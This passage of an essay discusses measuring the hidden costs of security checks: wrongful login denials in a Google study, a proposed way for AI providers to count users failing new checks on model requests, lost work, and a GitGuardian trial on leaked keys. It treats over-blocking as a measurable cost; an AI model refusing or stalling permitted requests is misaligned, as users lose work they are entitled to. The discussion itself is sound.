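Companies need to count wrongful denials just as carefully, and Google's study shows one way to do it. The researchers showed challenges to a random sample of 300,000 logins from familiar devices or networks, nearly all of which came from the accounts' real owners. Users could skip the challenge after five seconds, so nobody was locked out. Only 35% approved the login on their phone when asked, though the skip button probably lowered that figure. An AI provider could test a new check in the same way by showing it on routine requests to a model, letting users continue whether or not they pass, and recording how many fail.

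Lost work is harder to measure, because people don't report the questions they decided not to ask. The provider could compare how long customers take to finish similar tasks and how many stop using the model. Czapiński and Wolafka suggest that companies count how often staff use emergency procedures when there isn't an emergency. A rise would suggest that the normal route has become too slow. Companies should also check whether people have moved to unapproved AI services.

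Some useful trials would cost very little. GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails in 2025 to programmers who had published secrets. xAI's key kept working for two months after such a warning went to one employee. When it can identify the employer, GitGuardian could also send a random half of its warnings to the company's security team, then compare how many keys in each group still worked a week later. Employees might object to having their mistakes reported, and GitGuardian would have to test the keys without using them for anything else. But with so many leaks each year, it could have a clear answer within months.
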